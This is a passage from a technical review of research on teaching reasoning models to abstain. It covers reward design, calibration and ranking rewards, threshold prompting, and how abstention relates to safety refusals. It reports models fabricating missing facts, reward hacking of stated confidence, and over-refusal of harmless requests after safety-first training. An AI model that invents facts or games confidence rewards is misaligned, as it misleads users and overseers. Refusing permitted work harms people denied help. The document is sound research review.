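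Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, the same scheme that favours guessing in benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues measured the side effects on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less often on average. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets.

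Giving s1.1 more reasoning tokens made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. The models' reasoning often included doubts, yet they still gave a definite answer, sometimes after making up the missing facts. Results for Tülu 3, a series of models with public checkpoints from each training stage, suggest that the reward is one cause. Fine-tuning on examples and on preferences mostly improved abstention, except on questions that lacked context. The final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, reduced it.

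These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the problem has persisted. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models with their chat versions and also attributed the weakness to reasoning training. The models detected early on that information was missing, yet reasoned for at least as long as on answerable questions. Rewarding efficient reasoning improved abstention, which suggests the problem is partly a failure to stop reasoning.

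### Collapse under the abstention reward

The obvious remedy is to train on the abstention reward itself. Suppose half of the training questions are easy and half are hard, and the policy gets 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right. At t = 0.75, answering an easy question earns 0.6 on average and answering a hard one loses 2.2. The ideal policy answers only the easy ones and averages 0.3 over all questions, while a policy that answers everything averages −0.8.

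Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* how training can miss the ideal. If the policy's tendency to answer is partly shared across questions, large losses on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones. Let a be the probability of answering. The reward gradient and the KL penalty's pull towards the reference model both contain the factor a(1 − a). When a has fallen to 0.001, this factor shrinks both to about a thousandth of what they would otherwise be, and the policy is stuck abstaining. Meanwhile, the average reward has risen from −0.8 to nearly 0, so the training curve looks like progress.

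The researchers confirmed this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer. Within ten steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, although the model still got 94% to 97% right when forced to answer. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

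*KARL* (2026) describes a similar trap with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Once every response in a group is an abstention, the rewards are equal and learning stops.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. If one response in a group of eight answers the question and the other seven abstain, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1, 3 or 9. The threshold therefore moves to 0.5, and the policy learns to answer questions on which it has 60% confidence, even though the developer set t at 0.75. Che and colleagues note that earlier successes with abstention rewards used a penalty of 1, for which the threshold is 0.5 anyway.

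Even without a collapse, training can make a model abstain too much. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that answer from retrieved documents. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain raised its rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it then attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. The original model had correctly answered 43.2% of the questions that the fine-tuned model declined.

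### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Another approach is to make the model answer every question during training and state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call theirs Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q for the stated confidence, the reward is

z − (q − z)².

The squared term is the Brier score, an example of a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best by stating the true probability. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

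p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

This is highest at q = p, where it equals p². A model therefore does best when it reports its true confidence and chooses the answer most likely to be right.

The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier term. With the Brier term alone, the best expected reward for an answer with probability p of being correct is −p(1 − p), which is zero for an answer that is certainly wrong and −0.25 for one with an even chance. The model could get the maximum reward by giving absurd answers with zero confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, brings the problem back even with a reward for correctness. An answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong.

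Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the answers to many questions were uncertain. The last two columns show averages across six other datasets.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
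|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness reward made calibration worse on the other tasks, while RLCR nearly halved the original error. In mathematics, RLCR's calibration error was 0.10, against 0.26 for the correctness reward. Much of the benefit on familiar questions does not require changing the reward, since a separate classifier trained to predict the first model's mistakes reached a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA. But on the other tasks, the classifier's error was 0.24, and it ranked right answers above wrong ones less well than RLCR did.

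The reward needs monitoring, as any reward does. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) extends RLCR to rewards whose correctness term varies with confidence, and it reports reward hacking of the stated confidence on practical datasets.

Che and colleagues recommend the same separation to fix collapse. They train the model to answer and report its confidence, and apply a threshold only when the model is in use. They also give correctness twice the weight it has in RLCR, because at equal weights the incentive to improve answers vanishes on questions the model almost never gets right. On the mixture that had made the 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering, this raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. A developer can then use the same model with a threshold of 0.5 for film dates and 0.99 for doses.

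### Calibration and ranking

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good selection. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its risk–coverage curve is flat. Conversely, a model that assigns 0.52 confidence to every right answer and 0.51 to every wrong one is badly calibrated but allows perfect selection.

Luo and colleagues therefore reward ranking directly. Their method sorts a batch of answers by stated confidence and gives each a reward whose size depends on its position. The reward is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. In a batch of four, its size is 0.25 for the least confident answer, 0.58 for the next, then 1.08, and 2.08 for the most confident. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore about eight times as large when it is the most confident in the batch as when it is the least confident.

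They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the HotpotQA questions in this way and compared it with RLCR. The ranking method had a higher calibration error (0.24 against 0.05), but the tenth of its answers with the highest confidence were 66.0% correct, compared with 53.5% for RLCR. They also tested both models on 1,273 medical examination questions, a subject neither had trained on, using thresholds meant to give 75% accuracy. The ranking method answered 3.0% of the questions with 78.9% accuracy, and RLCR answered 1.4% with 72.2% accuracy, leaving the rest to people. That is 30 correct answers out of 38 and 13 out of 18, too few to show that one method is more reliable in medicine.

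How the developer sets the threshold determines whether the model's confidence scores must be calibrated or only rank answers well. If the developer has labelled questions like those the model will face, they can lower the threshold until the error rate reaches the limit, and only the ranking matters. If they instead apply Chow's rule, with a threshold derived from how much worse an error is than an abstention, the scores must be calibrated, so that answers given a probability of 0.99 are correct 99% of the time.

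### Asking a model to apply the threshold

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the threshold t in the prompt and letting the model decide whether to answer. Moon tested this on 12 checkpoints of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that they responded to the prompt's wording rather than to the value of t. At t = 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have led to more abstention.

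The models' poor knowledge of their own confidence doesn't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), they averaged 0.04. Larger models may do better. In the case study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains.

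A threshold outside the model guarantees that coverage never rises as t increases, but its performance still depends on the calibration data. When Moon calibrated confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied that calibration to questions about less popular subjects, the external threshold did worse at t = 0.75 than giving the model the option to answer "I abstain".

### Do the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism?

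Refusing harmful requests and abstaining when unsure have different goals, but they may share a mechanism inside the model. If they do, training a model to abstain could change how it responds to harmful requests. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for a shared mechanism using 213 matched sets of four prompts. Each set has one prompt that the model should decline for lack of knowledge, such as a request for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, and one that it should decline for safety, such as a request for a real person's private number. The other two prompts are answerable versions of these.

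For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues computed a direction in activation space by subtracting the model's average internal activations on the answerable prompts from those on the declined ones. In six models, the cosine between the knowledge direction and the safety direction peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, so the two largely overlap. They differed markedly only in the last layers, where the knowledge direction favoured words such as "presently" and the safety direction favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The researchers conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

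A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their answerable versions also separated knowledge refusals from theirs, with an accuracy of 0.80–0.86. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals reached only 0.58–0.63 on safety refusals, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The safety refusal signal therefore seems to be mostly a general signal for refusing, while the abstention signal contains more that is specific to missing knowledge.

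Other researchers found separate directions. Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?* (2026), reports an average cosine of only 0.049 across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with a maximum of 0.183. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 categories of refusal and typically found cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. Safety refusals formed one cluster, and refusals due to missing information or abilities formed another. Yet strengthening any of the directions had almost the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often.

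The choice of prompts may explain much of the disagreement. Son and colleagues matched topics closely, so many of their knowledge prompts also involve sensitive topics like private data or fraud. A model might treat a request for a fictional person's phone number partly as a privacy problem. They also kept only sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended. Their figures may therefore overstate the overlap for ordinary questions, such as the one about the poet.

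### Training order and over-refusal

Son and colleagues also trained models to do both, and the order of training mattered. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B, with over-refusal (refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous) in the last row.

| | Original | Knowledge, then safety | Safety, then knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.9% | 61.8% | 46.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 65.5% | 66.6% | 35.3% |
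| Trivia questions answered correctly | 63.1% | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Harmful requests refused (AdvBench) | 21.4% | 69.4% | 95.4% |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 26.4% | 15.2% | 74.8% |

Training on safety first produced a model that refused more harmful requests, but it also refused three-quarters of the harmless ones and lost much of its general ability. The Qwen and Gemma models showed the same pattern. Over-refusal was 66% for Qwen when safety came first and 18% when it came last, compared with 84% and 32% for Gemma.

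The training data in the final stage probably explains much of the over-refusal. The safety data included harmless requests that the model should answer, while the knowledge data taught it to decline more questions. Knowledge training alone raised Llama's over-refusal from 26.4% to 59.6%, and safety training alone cut it to 12.4%. A developer who must train for abstention last could therefore try mixing in harmless requests that sound dangerous. The loss of general ability is harder to explain, because neither stage alone reduced Llama's MMLU score below 57%.

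Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* that changing how readily a model abstains can also affect its safety refusals. A developer who trains either behaviour should therefore test both afterwards, using harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, unanswerable questions and answerable questions. The overall refusal rate could stay the same even if the model stopped refusing harmful requests and started declining answerable questions.
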